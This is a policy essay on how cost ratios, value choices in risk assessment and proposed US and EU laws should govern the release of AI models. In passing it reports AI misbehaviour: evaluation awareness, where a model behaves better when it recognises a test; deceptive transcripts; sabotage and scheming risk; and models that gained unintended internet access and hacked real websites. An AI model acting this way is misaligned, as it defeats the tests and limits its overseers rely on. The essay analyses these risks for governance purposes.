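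A common objection to doing more is that there is no global electorate or elected world parliament, and many governments that vote at the UN were not freely elected. Each country has one vote in the General Assembly, so Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts as much as India, with 1.4 billion. Voting by population would give China and India more than a third of the total. Under either rule, a majority vote would be a poor guide to what the people exposed to AI want.

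This is a strong objection to letting the UN set a binding cost ratio, but it doesn't justify ignoring foreigners. They could be consulted through an assembly chosen by lot, which needs no electorate. In 2021 the organisers of the Global Assembly picked 100 places at random, weighted by population, recruited one person near each, and had them deliberate on climate change before that year's UN conference. A similar assembly could discuss how many safe AI systems it would be worth withholding to stop one dangerous release. Governments would be free to ignore its conclusions, as they were in 2021.

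Neighbouring countries already have a stronger right over some hazardous projects. Under the Espoo Convention of 1991, a state planning a project such as a nuclear plant must notify any country the project might significantly harm, and give that country's public the same chance to comment as its own. For AI, a developer's home government could notify every country before a major release and publish its answers to their objections. But a right to comment can achieve little. In 2016 the convention's compliance committee found that Britain had failed to notify other countries properly about the Hinkley Point C nuclear plant, and construction went ahead.

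## Value choices inside a risk assessment: disclose them or defer

Suppose a legislature has settled on a cost ratio of 100 and decided whose losses count. The developer's safety team still has to estimate the chance that a model is dangerous, and must choose which dangers to look for, how to treat unclear results, when to stop testing and how to describe what it found. Each choice makes either false alarms or missed dangers more likely, so the team can change the decision while the ratio stays at 100.

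### Three choices in one safety report

Some developers set out their reasoning in a *safety case*, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. In February 2026, Anthropic published an argument of this kind about Claude Opus 4.6's *sabotage risk*, the risk that the model's own actions contribute to a catastrophe. Anthropic judged this risk "very low but not negligible".

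To reach that conclusion, Anthropic had to choose which threat to assess, and it left out cases in which people deliberately use the model to do harm. This is a sensible way to divide the work, but it affects the answer. Suppose the 3% chance of danger in the running example consists of 0.5 percentage points from the model's own actions and 2.5 from criminals misusing it. At a ratio of 100 the decision threshold is 0.99%, so an assessor who studied only the model's own actions would favour release, and one who studied both would withhold the model.

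Anthropic's broader risk report of August 2026 covered misalignment, automated AI research, and biological and chemical weapons. Mowshowitz's commentary *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) calls it odd that the company left cyberattacks out of its main threats, though he understands the argument that they aren't catastrophic enough on their own. A "low" rating that excludes cyberattacks is of little use to a hospital patient whose main danger is a cyberattack.

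Anthropic also had to decide how much weak evidence was enough. It had tested whether Opus 4.6 pursued goals that its developers didn't intend. METR (2026) reviewed the report in March and thought these tests might not be sensitive enough because of *evaluation awareness*, where a model recognises a test and may behave better than usual. METR had noticed some minor misbehaviour that the tests missed and suspected there was more, so it recommended deeper investigation. More testing makes a missed danger less likely but delays a safe model.

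METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but added that it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used Opus 4.6 for weeks without a major incident. A developer can't have that evidence before a general release, and it is weaker than it looks. If a dangerous model had a 30% chance of causing a visible incident in its first few weeks, seeing none would lower a 3% estimate that the model is dangerous only to 2.1%. Incidents can also go unnoticed. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's models had unintended internet access in 141,006 test runs and hacked real websites three times, and that the company found out only when it reviewed old records after OpenAI's break-in at Hugging Face.

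The third choice was which label to give the risk. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Mowshowitz reports that the company's individual claims still pointed to "very low", and that it chose the higher rating because it had become less certain. Another company with the same evidence might have kept the lower rating.

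Anthropic doesn't publish probabilities for its labels. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which summarises climate research for governments, publishes a range for each of its terms, and "very unlikely" means a probability of up to 10%. A 3% chance that a model is dangerous is therefore "very unlikely" on the IPCC's scale, but the developer should still withhold the model if a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm.

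Similar choices affect other assessments. Opus 4.6 had reached the top of most of Anthropic's tests of autonomous work, so, as METR points out, Anthropic's February 2026 risk report relied mainly on a survey of 16 staff. The report argued from the survey that the model couldn't easily do an entry-level researcher's job, and that the risk from automated research was therefore very low. Even if all 16 had been chosen at random and had said no, up to about one in six of the other staff might have said yes, at the usual 95% confidence level. If 60 people had been asked and all had said no, the figure would have been about one in twenty. Whether the extra interviews are worth the trouble depends on how bad a missed danger would be.

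Google DeepMind has argued that a model could not scheme against its developers because it lacked stealth and awareness of its situation. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) reports an analysis that found the company's test tasks gave only weak support to the stronger versions of these claims. Anthropic's *System Card* (July 2026) for Claude Opus 5 compared the model with Claude Fable 5, which the company had already rated as posing very low alignment risk. The comparison saves work, but if the company underestimated Fable 5's risk, it may also underestimate Opus 5's.

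### Reporting only a probability

A safety team could keep values out of an assessment by reporting a probability and letting somebody else decide. Jeffrey (1956), in *Valuation and Acceptance of Scientific Hypotheses*, proposed this in reply to Rudner, who had argued that scientists make value judgments whenever they accept a hypothesis.

Jeffrey imagined a scientist testing whether a batch of polio vaccine is free of live virus. A doctor may want to give the vaccine to a child, and a vet to a pet monkey. If the evidence is good enough for the monkey but not for the child, a scientist who simply accepts or rejects the hypothesis will be wrong for one of them. A standard set for the most demanding user would be too strict for everybody else. Jeffrey concluded that the scientist should give the doctor and the vet the same probability and let each weigh the consequences.

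AI developers face the same problem when they consider more than one kind of release. If a missed danger is 100 times as bad as a false alarm for general release, but only 10 times as bad for release to 200 vetted users, a 3% chance of danger justifies withholding the model from the public but not from the vetted users. A safety team that reported only "unsafe" would hide the option of a limited release.

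Jeffrey's point also counts against the common habit of making every assumption in a safety case cautious. Suppose the true chance of danger is 0.1%, and a team makes five cautious assumptions that each double its estimate. The team will report 3.2%, and a regulator that treats a missed danger as 100 times as bad as a false alarm would then withhold a model it should release. Exaggerating the probability threefold has the same effect as raising that ratio from 100 to about 300. Someone who wants to be more cautious should raise the ratio openly instead of inflating the probability.

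Rudner argued that reporting a probability of 3% already means accepting a hypothesis. Jeffrey replied that it isn't a scientist's job to accept hypotheses, including hypotheses about probabilities. He considered Rudner's objection one of the most serious difficulties for his view and admitted that such difficulties might be fatal to it, but he thought they couldn't rescue the view that scientists accept hypotheses.

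Douglas has a stronger reply, because she looks at how scientists arrive at the probability. In one of her examples, pathologists examined the same slides of rat livers in 1978, 1980 and 1990 to find out whether dioxin causes cancer, and they disagreed about how many slides showed tumours. Counting borderline slides as cancer makes a false alarm about the chemical more likely, and counting them as healthy makes a missed danger more likely. Scientists can't avoid this choice by reporting a probability, because the probability depends on the count.

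AI testers often have to interpret borderline results too. Suppose testers read 400 transcripts of a model at work. In 4 of them the model clearly deceived its user, and in 12 more it may have deceived the user or made a mistake. The rate of deception is 1% if they count only the clear cases and 4% if they count all 16. A decision-maker who receives only one of these figures can't tell that the testers made a choice.

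### Hedged reports

The testers could report both figures. In 2013 the philosopher Gregor Betz defended the ideal of value-free science on roughly these grounds, arguing that scientists can avoid value judgments by weakening their claims until nobody could reasonably doubt them. They can give a range instead of a single number, or state a result conditionally, as in "if the unclear transcripts are honest mistakes, the rate is 1%". Unlike Jeffrey, Betz didn't require scientists to give a probability. His model was the IPCC, which advises experts who can't agree on a range to report something vaguer, such as an order of magnitude.

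In *The example of the IPCC does not vindicate the Value Free Ideal*, the philosopher Stephen John replies that the IPCC still has to translate what scientists know into terms policy-makers can use. Steele makes a related point about advisers who must report in a set form. An adviser whose doubts fall between "low" and "very low" has to pick one, and has reason to avoid the worse mistake.

An assessor can also hedge only so far. A safety team that put the chance of danger between 0% and 100% would always be right, but nobody could use the result. A narrower range is more useful but more likely to be wrong, so somebody has to decide how wide to make it. And when the threshold falls inside the range, as with the earlier range of 1% to 8%, the estimate doesn't settle the decision.

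Hedging is worth doing anyway, and many AI researchers don't. *Applications of Risk Science to AI Fairness Evaluation* (Wilson, Kang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed studies of bias in AI hiring tools and found that 75% of the time researchers reported results without estimating how much those results might vary. The paper recommends giving a probability together with a judgment of how strong the knowledge behind it is. A careful study with little data would then report weak knowledge, and a regulator could see that it might be worth waiting for more data. The paper covers hiring, but its advice applies equally to catastrophic risks, for which data are usually scarcer.

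### Disclosing the choices

Under the *transparency model*, assessors make the value choices themselves and disclose them. The philosophers Kevin Elliott and Daniel McKaughan argue that scientists should disclose enough for readers to trace a conclusion back to the values behind it and work out what they would have concluded from their own values. They call this *backtracking*. Rudner had asked for something similar in *The Scientist qua Scientist Makes Value Judgments*, writing that objectivity lies at least in becoming precise about which value judgments scientists make and which they might have made.

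A worked example for AI comes from Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues (2025), in *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse*. Their imaginary developer wants to show that its safeguards keep the expected harm from misuse below a threshold, *T*. It does this in four steps:

1. Experts write a set of harmful requests that represents what a would-be attacker might ask.
2. Paid testers try to get the model to answer them, and the developer records how long this takes.
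3. A mathematical model compares that effort with how much time attackers would be willing to spend, and estimates how much harm the AI system adds.
4. The developer keeps testing after release, and fixes the safeguards or restricts access before the estimate exceeds *T*.

Clymer and colleagues state their choices openly. The case covers only *novices*, meaning people with little or no relevant experience and less than $30,000 to spend, so someone who worries about a terrorist group with $1 million can see that the case doesn't cover it. An attempt counts only if a novice works on it for more than two weeks. They assume that the developer can fix a failing safeguard within a month, and admit in a footnote that the month is arbitrary. They also put an example of the mathematical model on a website for readers to explore.

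In *Epistemic trust and the ethics of science communication*, John uses climate science to argue that scientists have no basic obligation to be transparent, sincere, open or honest. John reasons that the public often has a false picture of how science works, and that people who expect scientists to be free of values may reject conclusions that deserve their trust when they learn about ordinary value choices. Kelsall rejects this view in *The trust-based communicative obligations of expert authorities*, describing it as permitting even lies to sustain trust in scientists.

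John's objection is plausible for an independent scientific body that has earned public trust. It is much weaker for a company assessing its own product, because the public has no good reason to trust the company without checking. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* describes an eleven-month gap that Anthropic disclosed in its August 2026 report, along with a less favourable verdict on itself than its February one. Readers in February couldn't have known about the gap, so if the disclosure made them trust the company's ratings less, it corrected a mistake.

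A more serious problem is that readers can't rerun the evaluation. Even if they put their own cost ratio into a formula, they can't read the secret transcripts to decide which ones show deception. Companies have good reasons for some of this secrecy, since a detailed account of how a model helps with a biological weapon could help someone make one. Anthropic's policy therefore provides for redactions in its risk reports and for outside reviewers. METR's reviewers saw non-public material, so they could question particular claims. Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust can request an outside review, but according to Mowshowitz it had not done so for the August report.

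Length is another obstacle. The August report runs to 186 pages, and Mowshowitz, who reads such documents regularly, found it hard to get through. A hospital manager is unlikely to try, so transparency helps most readers only if someone they trust reads the report for them.

### Using the public's values

Under the *deference model*, assessors use the values of the public or an authorised body instead of their own. The philosopher Andrew Schroeder argues that scientists who must rely on values should use democratic ones, and that this gives the public a better reason for trust than disclosure does. A reader who learns that an assessor used values she rejects has no reason to rely on the result. If the values came from a fair public process, she can at least accept that there was some legitimacy in using them.

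Other versions differ on what counts as the public's values. Kristen Intemann thinks value judgments in climate modelling are legitimate when they promote aims that a democracy has endorsed. Philip Kitcher appeals to what people would decide in an ideal discussion, in which they were well informed and took one another's needs seriously. Schroeder would filter out values that a democracy can't legitimately act on, such as racist ones, and correct those that rest on factual mistakes. Surveys and citizens' panels can record what people value, but somebody still has to decide which values to filter out or correct.

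Suppose 55% of people would count borderline transcripts as deception and 45% wouldn't. An assessor who defers to the majority gives the other 45% a result they would reject, without telling them how close the choice was. If she reports both results, she is using the transparency model instead of deferring. Deference works better when a legislature or agency has already settled the disagreement, because the assessor can follow its decision without judging which side should have won.

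**Objectionable values.** Suppose most citizens want deaths abroad to count for nothing. An assessor who follows them helps to endanger foreigners, who had no vote. If she ignores this preference, she overrules the public on a matter that could decide whether the system is released. Kitcher's ideal discussion would probably exclude the preference, but the assessor has to imagine that discussion and may imagine people agreeing with her. A published rule would limit her discretion. For example, a law could require assessors to count every death equally and otherwise follow the agency's adopted values.

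Schroeder also worries about scientists who must use values they strongly reject. An AI tester who thinks the ratio should be 1,000 might have to sign a report that favours release at a ratio of 30. Asking her to calculate the official result would be fair if she were free to publish her own beside it.

The hardest case is an assessor who works for the developer, which is also the usual case in AI. In one poll, 81% of Americans put safety ahead of innovation and 69% thought it important to stay competitive with China. An employee told to use "the public's values" could cite either figure. Her employer gains from a release, so she has a reason to prefer the second, and the result would appear to have public backing. Deference protects the public here only if somebody outside the company sets the values before the assessment begins.

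No agency can decide everything in advance. An assessment team may make hundreds of small judgments, such as how to read an unclear transcript or when to end a test, many of which no one will have anticipated.

### The 3% model in three reports

Suppose the safety team has finished its assessment of the 3% model. If it follows Jeffrey, it reports only that "the chance that this model is seriously dangerous is 3%." Any regulator could compare that figure with its own threshold, but couldn't tell from it that the figure includes misuse or that the team treated unclear results as harmless.

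A report under the transparency model would show how the decision changes with the cost ratio and the team's own choices. For example, counting the unclear results as signs of danger might raise the estimate from 3% to 8%.

| Cost ratio (threshold) | Model's own actions only: 0.5% | Misuse included: 3% | Misuse included, unclear results counted as danger: 8% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (9.1%) | release | release | release |
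| 30 (3.2%) | release | release | withhold |
| 100 (0.99%) | release | withhold | withhold |
| 1,000 (0.10%) | withhold | withhold | withhold |

People with ratios of 10 and 1,000 can ignore the team's choices, because none of those choices changes their decision. Someone with a ratio of 100 needs to know whether the team included misuse, but not how it treated unclear results. Someone with a ratio of 30 should ask an outside reviewer to look at the unclear results before anything else. The table doesn't show whether 0.5%, 3% and 8% are good estimates.

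Under the deference model, the report would give one result and say who chose the values: "The national regulator has set a cost ratio of 100 and requires us to include misuse. The estimated chance of danger is 3%, and the threshold is 0.99%. We should withhold the model." This is the easiest report to act on. A user who thinks the ratio is too high knows to complain to the regulator, and the company can't lower the ratio to suit itself. But readers can't see how much the result depends on including misuse.

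### Which choices to disclose and which to defer

Different kinds of value choice should be treated differently. The best report would give the result under the publicly set ratio first, followed by the table.

| Choice | Who should make it | What the report should contain |
|---|---|---|
| The cost ratio, which harms count, and whose losses count | A public body, before the assessment | The values used, who set them, and results under other ratios |
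| How to treat unclear evidence, and when to stop testing | The assessors, with outside reviewers who can see the evidence | The choice made, the main alternative, and whether the alternative changes the decision |
| What "low" and "very low" mean | A public body or standards organisation | A fixed range of probabilities for each label |
| Minor technical conventions | The assessors, following a common standard | Only the conventions that could change the decision |

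The reasons for deferring are strongest for the choices in the first row. Laypeople can understand these value choices, which affect everyone exposed, and the developer has a financial interest in them. Decisions about how to treat unclear evidence require technical knowledge and come up during the work, so a public body can't easily make them. Disclosure suits these decisions better, provided that reviewers can examine the secret material on behalf of people who can't.

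The advice on disclosure could be wrong. To test it, researchers could randomly give hospital managers and legislators either a headline figure or the full table, then ask whether they would release the model. If the table didn't help people choose the option that fitted their own ratio, and only made them distrust careful assessors, John's objection would hold for AI too. Reviewers could also redo a sample of assessments with the alternative choices. If the decision almost never changed, developers could leave out most of the detail.

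Deference would fail if assessors responded to a fixed ratio by adjusting their probabilities. At a ratio of 100, a developer that wants to release a model needs an estimate below 0.99%. After a regulator announced that ratio, developers' estimates might begin to cluster at 0.8% or 0.9% while outside reviewers with the same evidence kept arriving at 2% or 3%. If so, the developers would still be setting the costs through their estimates.

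## Making the chosen costs bind and correcting them

A public body can set a cost ratio of 100, but a developer can still release the 3% model if nobody else has the power to stop it. The developer can also accept the ratio and adjust its estimate to justify the release. The ratio makes a difference only if someone who doesn't gain from the release can check the estimate and act on it.

In early December 2026, no US federal law gave anyone the job of enforcing and correcting the chosen costs. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) reports that several bills were circulating, but lawmakers had not agreed on the core ideas or on whether federal rules should override state ones. Democrats will control Congress from January 2027, but Trump, who can veto a bill, has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

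### What the companies have promised

On 29 September 2026, Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page voluntary agreement. Each company is to have internal controls on its models, a team that checks those controls, an outside auditor, and an independent board committee to oversee the results.

An article in the National Law Review points out that the Accord has no penalties, puts no agency in charge, doesn't specify auditors' qualifications and doesn't require companies to publish the audits. The auditor checks only whether a company's controls work as the company intended, so a company that thought a missed danger no worse than a false alarm could pass every audit.

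Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which they hope to launch by early 2027. It would set standards for testing models before release, reporting incidents and certifying auditors (Stan, 2026, *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI*). The companies have not said how it would enforce these standards. The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026) traces the idea to Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, who expected most of the money to come from industry.

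Their model is the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body that regulates US brokerage firms. The firms pay for it, and it can fine or expel them. But the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), a federal agency, must approve most of FINRA's rules, and a broker FINRA punishes can appeal to the SEC and then to a federal court. Austin argues that FINRA works only because of this oversight, which the new authority would lack. Stan reports that the companies had wanted a federal overseer, but a draft executive order didn't win enough support within the administration.

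Without an overseer, the largest developers could be lenient with their own models and demanding with smaller rivals, and the resulting false alarms would harm those rivals. Aidan Gomez, the chief executive of Cohere, has accused the largest developers of forming a "cartel". Investors, as customers of the brokerage industry, can take disputes with their brokers to FINRA's arbitrators. A hospital patient who has never used a model would need a different way to bring a complaint.

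Anthropic also promised in September 2026 to embed outside evaluators in the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. These evaluators could notice if a developer skewed an estimate to get below a threshold, but they couldn't stop a release. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026), an advocacy group, and other organisations told Senate leaders that such commitments reach "only as far as tech companies will allow them to". They asked for mandatory audits and standards set by the government.

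### State laws and the European Union

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties from January 2027. Neither law creates an official who can block a dangerous release. New York's legislature first passed a version that banned the release of models that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but the final law left the ban out. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office lists Illinois's SB 315 as a closely related law.

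Another California bill, SB 813, proposed in 2025 that state-approved private bodies certify developers, who would then gain some protection from lawsuits. A certifier that developers choose has a reason to be lenient, and this protection would make a lenient certificate more valuable.

The European Commission has the strongest powers now in force. Since August 2026 it has been able to enforce the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models by evaluating a model, requiring precautions, restricting the model in the EU market or withdrawing it, and fining the developer up to 3% of its worldwide turnover. To require precautions against a systemic risk, the Commission needs a "serious and substantiated concern". That standard sets no minimum number of deaths, so officials choose the ratio between the costs of false alarms and missed dangers case by case, starting from criteria the companies wrote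 under the Code of Practice.

### The federal bills

The most detailed US proposal is the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) counted 11 co-sponsors from both parties in November, but the House had not voted on the bill.

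Under the bill, the largest developers would have to hire an independent verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. The verifier would judge whether a developer's precautions are good enough for a model's expected benefits to "outweigh its level of catastrophic risk", given the probability and size of each. This test is close to a verbal version of the threshold formula, but it doesn't settle how many lost benefits equal one death. In the earlier cost-benefit example, a verifier that valued a life at $8 million would favour release and one that used $14.2 million would favour withholding, and the developer could hire the first. The test also ignores whether the people who benefit are the people in danger, which Hansson's criterion would not allow.

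Commerce would have to revoke a verifier's licence if models the verifier had approved turned out to lack adequate protection, unless the developer had ignored its advice. Commerce would not revoke a licence for too many false alarms, though the verifier might lose customers.

A developer could also fail the verifier's test without a penalty for the failure itself. The bill would fine companies up to $1 million a day for refusing access, failing to file reports or breaking their own frameworks. The Secretary of Commerce could suspend a model only if it posed an *imminent* catastrophic risk. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that the government would see a lot but could act only on large events. Fathom (2026), a non-profit that promotes private verifiers, supports the bill but wants the government to be able to make companies close gaps earlier.

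Other proposals place the burden of doubt differently:

- **Duty of care.** Senators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, according to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026). Two weeks later Everett and Gold (2026), in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*, reported that the talks had stalled.
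- **Approval before release.** Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligence and require government approval before companies deploy other advanced models (Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US*).
- **A court order.** Anthropic has given lawmakers a draft under which only a federal judge could halt a model, at the Commerce Department's request.

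The difference matters when the evidence is unclear, as with the earlier range of 1% to 8%. The Sanders–Casar bill would make the developer wait until officials were satisfied, while Anthropic's draft would let it release the model until officials had convinced a judge.

| Arrangement | Who writes the standard | Who applies it, and who pays | Who can stop a release | Who can appeal | Who speaks for third parties |
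|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| White House Accord | Each company | Its staff and an auditor it chooses and pays | The company | Nobody, since no outsider decides | Nobody |
| Standards Authority (planned) | A body the developers set up | Auditors it certifies, mostly with industry money | Undecided | Undecided | Nobody so far |
| SB 53 and the RAISE Act | Each company, on topics the law lists | The company, at its own expense | The company | The developer, against a penalty | State officials, if a company breaks its duties |
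| EU AI Act | The company and the Commission | The Commission, with public money | The Commission | The developer, in EU courts | The Commission, which independent scientists can alert |
| FRONTIER Act (bill) | Congress, with details from Commerce | A licensed verifier that the developer hires and pays | The commerce secretary | The developer | Commerce |
| Anthropic's draft | Congress, if it adopts the text | Registered evaluators that the developer may pay | A federal judge | The developer, presumably in a higher court | Commerce |

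### How a harm trigger sets the ratio

Under Anthropic's draft bill, the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of causing over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or badly hurting more than 50 people. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that the risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model evading its developer's controls. These conditions implicitly set the relative costs of false alarms and missed dangers.

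Below the trigger, the draft gives missed dangers no weight. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of causing $900 million of damage, and withholding it would lose $300 million if it were safe. The expected loss is $810 million from releasing it and $30 million from withholding it. The government still couldn't act, because the damage would be below the trigger's $1 billion threshold. A model that could help someone kill 500 people with nerve gas would also fall outside the trigger, which covers biological weapons but not chemical ones, whereas the FRONTIER Act covers both.

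Above the trigger, the ratio depends on how likely a harm must be to count as "imminent". An example is the model that would kill 1,000 people if dangerous and bring $300 million of benefits if safe.

| Chance of danger needed for a halt | Implied cost ratio | Implied value of each life | Could the government stop the model at 3%? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1 | $300,000 | No |
| 10% | 9 | $2.7 million | No |
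| 2.1% | 47 | $14.2 million | Yes |
| 1% | 99 | $29.7 million | Yes |

The published accounts of Anthropic's draft give no percentage, so a judge might have to choose one. American judges usually require harm to be likely, not just possible, before they grant a preliminary injunction. A judge who applied that standard here would be near the top row. The FRONTIER Act doesn't give a percentage either. It defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one that is "foreseeable and material". A commerce secretary who considered 3% material could stop the model, and a successor who disagreed could let it go ahead.

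Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill* reports that the draft mirrors language in California's SB 53. The California law uses thresholds of $1 billion and 50 people to decide which risks a company must plan for and report. A false alarm there creates some paperwork, whereas under Anthropic's draft it takes a safe model away from its users, so there is no reason to expect the same thresholds to suit both purposes.

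A limit on *expected* harm would avoid some of these problems. If the government could act whenever the expected loss from a release exceeded $300 million, it could stop both the model with a 90% chance of causing $900 million of damage and, if each life is valued at $14.2 million, the model with a 3% chance of killing 1,000 people. But officials would have to defend a probability in court, and forecasters often can't support one well.

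### Why a developer might want a narrow trigger

Anthropic has an obvious interest in limiting the government's power over its products, and a recent grievance. In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to bar foreigners from two of Anthropic's models, and the company cut off everyone to avoid breaking the rules by accident. The News International's *What Anthropic's draft AI bill would let Washington block?* reports that access stopped on 12 June and returned on 1 July.

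American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* describes these restrictions as ad hoc and attributes this to the lack of a clear legal framework. The Center for American Progress considers the administration's measures a de facto licensing regime. A commentator at the Institute for Law & AI wrote that the halt may or may not have been wise, depending on whom you believe about how serious the underlying vulnerability was. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the halt was a false alarm.

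A government could also misuse this power to punish caution. Austin reports that Trump threatened AI companies with "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" if they tried to slow down. Because officials might punish a company for its politics or its caution, they should have to give evidence and reasons and face a judge. Anthropic's draft requires a judge, and this safeguard would still work if the trigger were lower. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, according to CNA.

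Like the FRONTIER Act, the draft would also override some state rules on risk disclosure, audits and incident reports. If Congress set the ratio too low, California couldn't correct it by requiring more.

### Counting both kinds of mistake

Whoever sets the ratio will probably get it wrong at first, and missed dangers are much easier to notice than false alarms. The FRONTIER Act would require developers to report serious incidents within 72 hours, and Congress would receive an anonymised annual summary from 2028. The Act would not require anyone to report how many safe models the government had held back, or what losses the delays had caused.

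A public register could cover both false alarms and missed dangers. For each decision to release, delay or stop a model, it would record the estimated probability, the cost ratio, the expected cost of waiting and what happened later. Officials could learn something about a withheld model from further tests, a limited release, or what happened after a rival released a similar one.

They would need to read the register carefully, because a sensible policy can produce many false alarms. Suppose a regulator counts a missed danger as 100 times as costly as a false alarm, and stops 20 models that each have a 3% chance of being dangerous. On average, about 19 of the 20 will be safe. The halts are still worthwhile, because at this ratio a halt is justified if more than about one such model in a hundred is dangerous. If 5 of the 20 turned out to be dangerous, the estimates would be far too low. If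 the regulator had stopped 1,000 such models and only one was dangerous, they would be far too high. Neither result would show that the ratio was wrong. To judge the ratio, people would have to look at how much the delays and accidents had actually cost and decide whether they would make the same trade again.

### Review dates

Without a fixed date for review, a ratio can outlast the reasons for it. The FRONTIER Act would require officials to review the rules for company frameworks every year, and the thresholds for coverage every two years. But officials could only raise those thresholds, which would exempt more developers. If more efficient methods let a small company train a dangerous model with less computing power than the bill's minimum, Congress would have to pass another law to cover that company.

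Inflation would also change the trigger. At 3% a year, $1 billion in twenty years will be worth about $550 million in today's money, so the government could act on smaller losses. The limit of 50 people would stay the same.

Under the FRONTIER Act, a final order to suspend a model would lapse after 90 days unless the secretary made a new finding, but permission to sell a model would never expire. The bill would also suspend state safety laws with no end date. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that Obernolte and Trahan's earlier draft would have suspended other state AI laws for three years unless Congress renewed the suspension. The same limit would suit the suspension of state frontier safety laws.

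### Reasons and appeals for both sides

The FRONTIER Act would give good protection to a developer that the government stopped. The developer could ask for a hearing within 10 days and would get a decision within 30 days of asking. The secretary would have to show adequate evidence, disclose the information behind the order and state what would end it. The developer could then go to court.

People who thought the government had wrongly allowed a release would have much less recourse than a developer whose model it had stopped. They could report an incident confidentially, but officials would have to review developers' reports and could ignore the public's. The secretary would publish the reasons for a final order to stop a model but wouldn't have to publish any for leaving one on sale. These people also couldn't easily go to court, because the Supreme Court held in *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985)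 that judges should normally not review an agency's decision not to enforce the law.

Congress could let groups such as hospital associations petition the secretary to suspend or restrict a model, just as developers can ask for an order to end. The secretary would have to reply in writing within 14 days, the same deadline the bill sets for developers' requests. The secretary could quickly dismiss repeated petitions that contained no new evidence, as the bill already allows for developers' repeated requests.

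To be useful to the people exposed, the reply should give the estimated range of risk, the cost ratio and who set it, the precautions that hospitals or maintainers should take, and the date when officials will look again. Developers would already have to publish their own risk assessments before release, but those explain why the company is satisfied, and a hospital also needs the government's reasons.

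### A checklist for judging a procedure

The questions below apply to any arrangement for setting and enforcing the ratio. The table gives the answers for the White House Accord, which is in effect but voluntary, and the FRONTIER Act, which would be binding if Congress passed it.

| Question | White House Accord | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| Does someone who doesn't gain from the release set the ratio? | No, each company sets its own | Partly. Congress requires benefits to outweigh risks, but verifiers decide how to weigh them |
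| Do the people exposed have a say in it? | No | Only through their representatives and public comments on regulations |
| Do the losses of foreigners and future people count? | It doesn't specify | Foreigners' deaths count, since the limit is 50 "people", but it doesn't mention future people |
| Does the estimate come from someone the developer can't choose? | No | No, although Commerce can order an extra assessment |
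| Can an outsider stop a release before anyone is harmed? | No | Yes, if a catastrophic risk is imminent |
| Do the people exposed receive reasons? | No | For final orders to stop a model, but not for decisions to allow one |
| Can both sides appeal? | No | Developers can, and people exposed can't |
| Does anyone publish both kinds of mistake? | No | Partly, through incident summaries and final orders |
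| Do officials review the rules on fixed dates, and can they both tighten and loosen them? | No | They review the rules, but can change the coverage thresholds in only one direction |

The fourth question is especially important, because a developer that chooses its own assessor can undermine good answers to the other questions. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone and colleagues tested this with industrial plants in Gujarat, India, in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013). Plants normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who tended to report readings just below the legal limit. The researchers assigned auditors to a randomly chosen group of plants, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and had other inspectors recheck some of the readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. Congress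 could copy this arrangement by having the Commerce Department assign the verifiers and pay them from a levy on developers.
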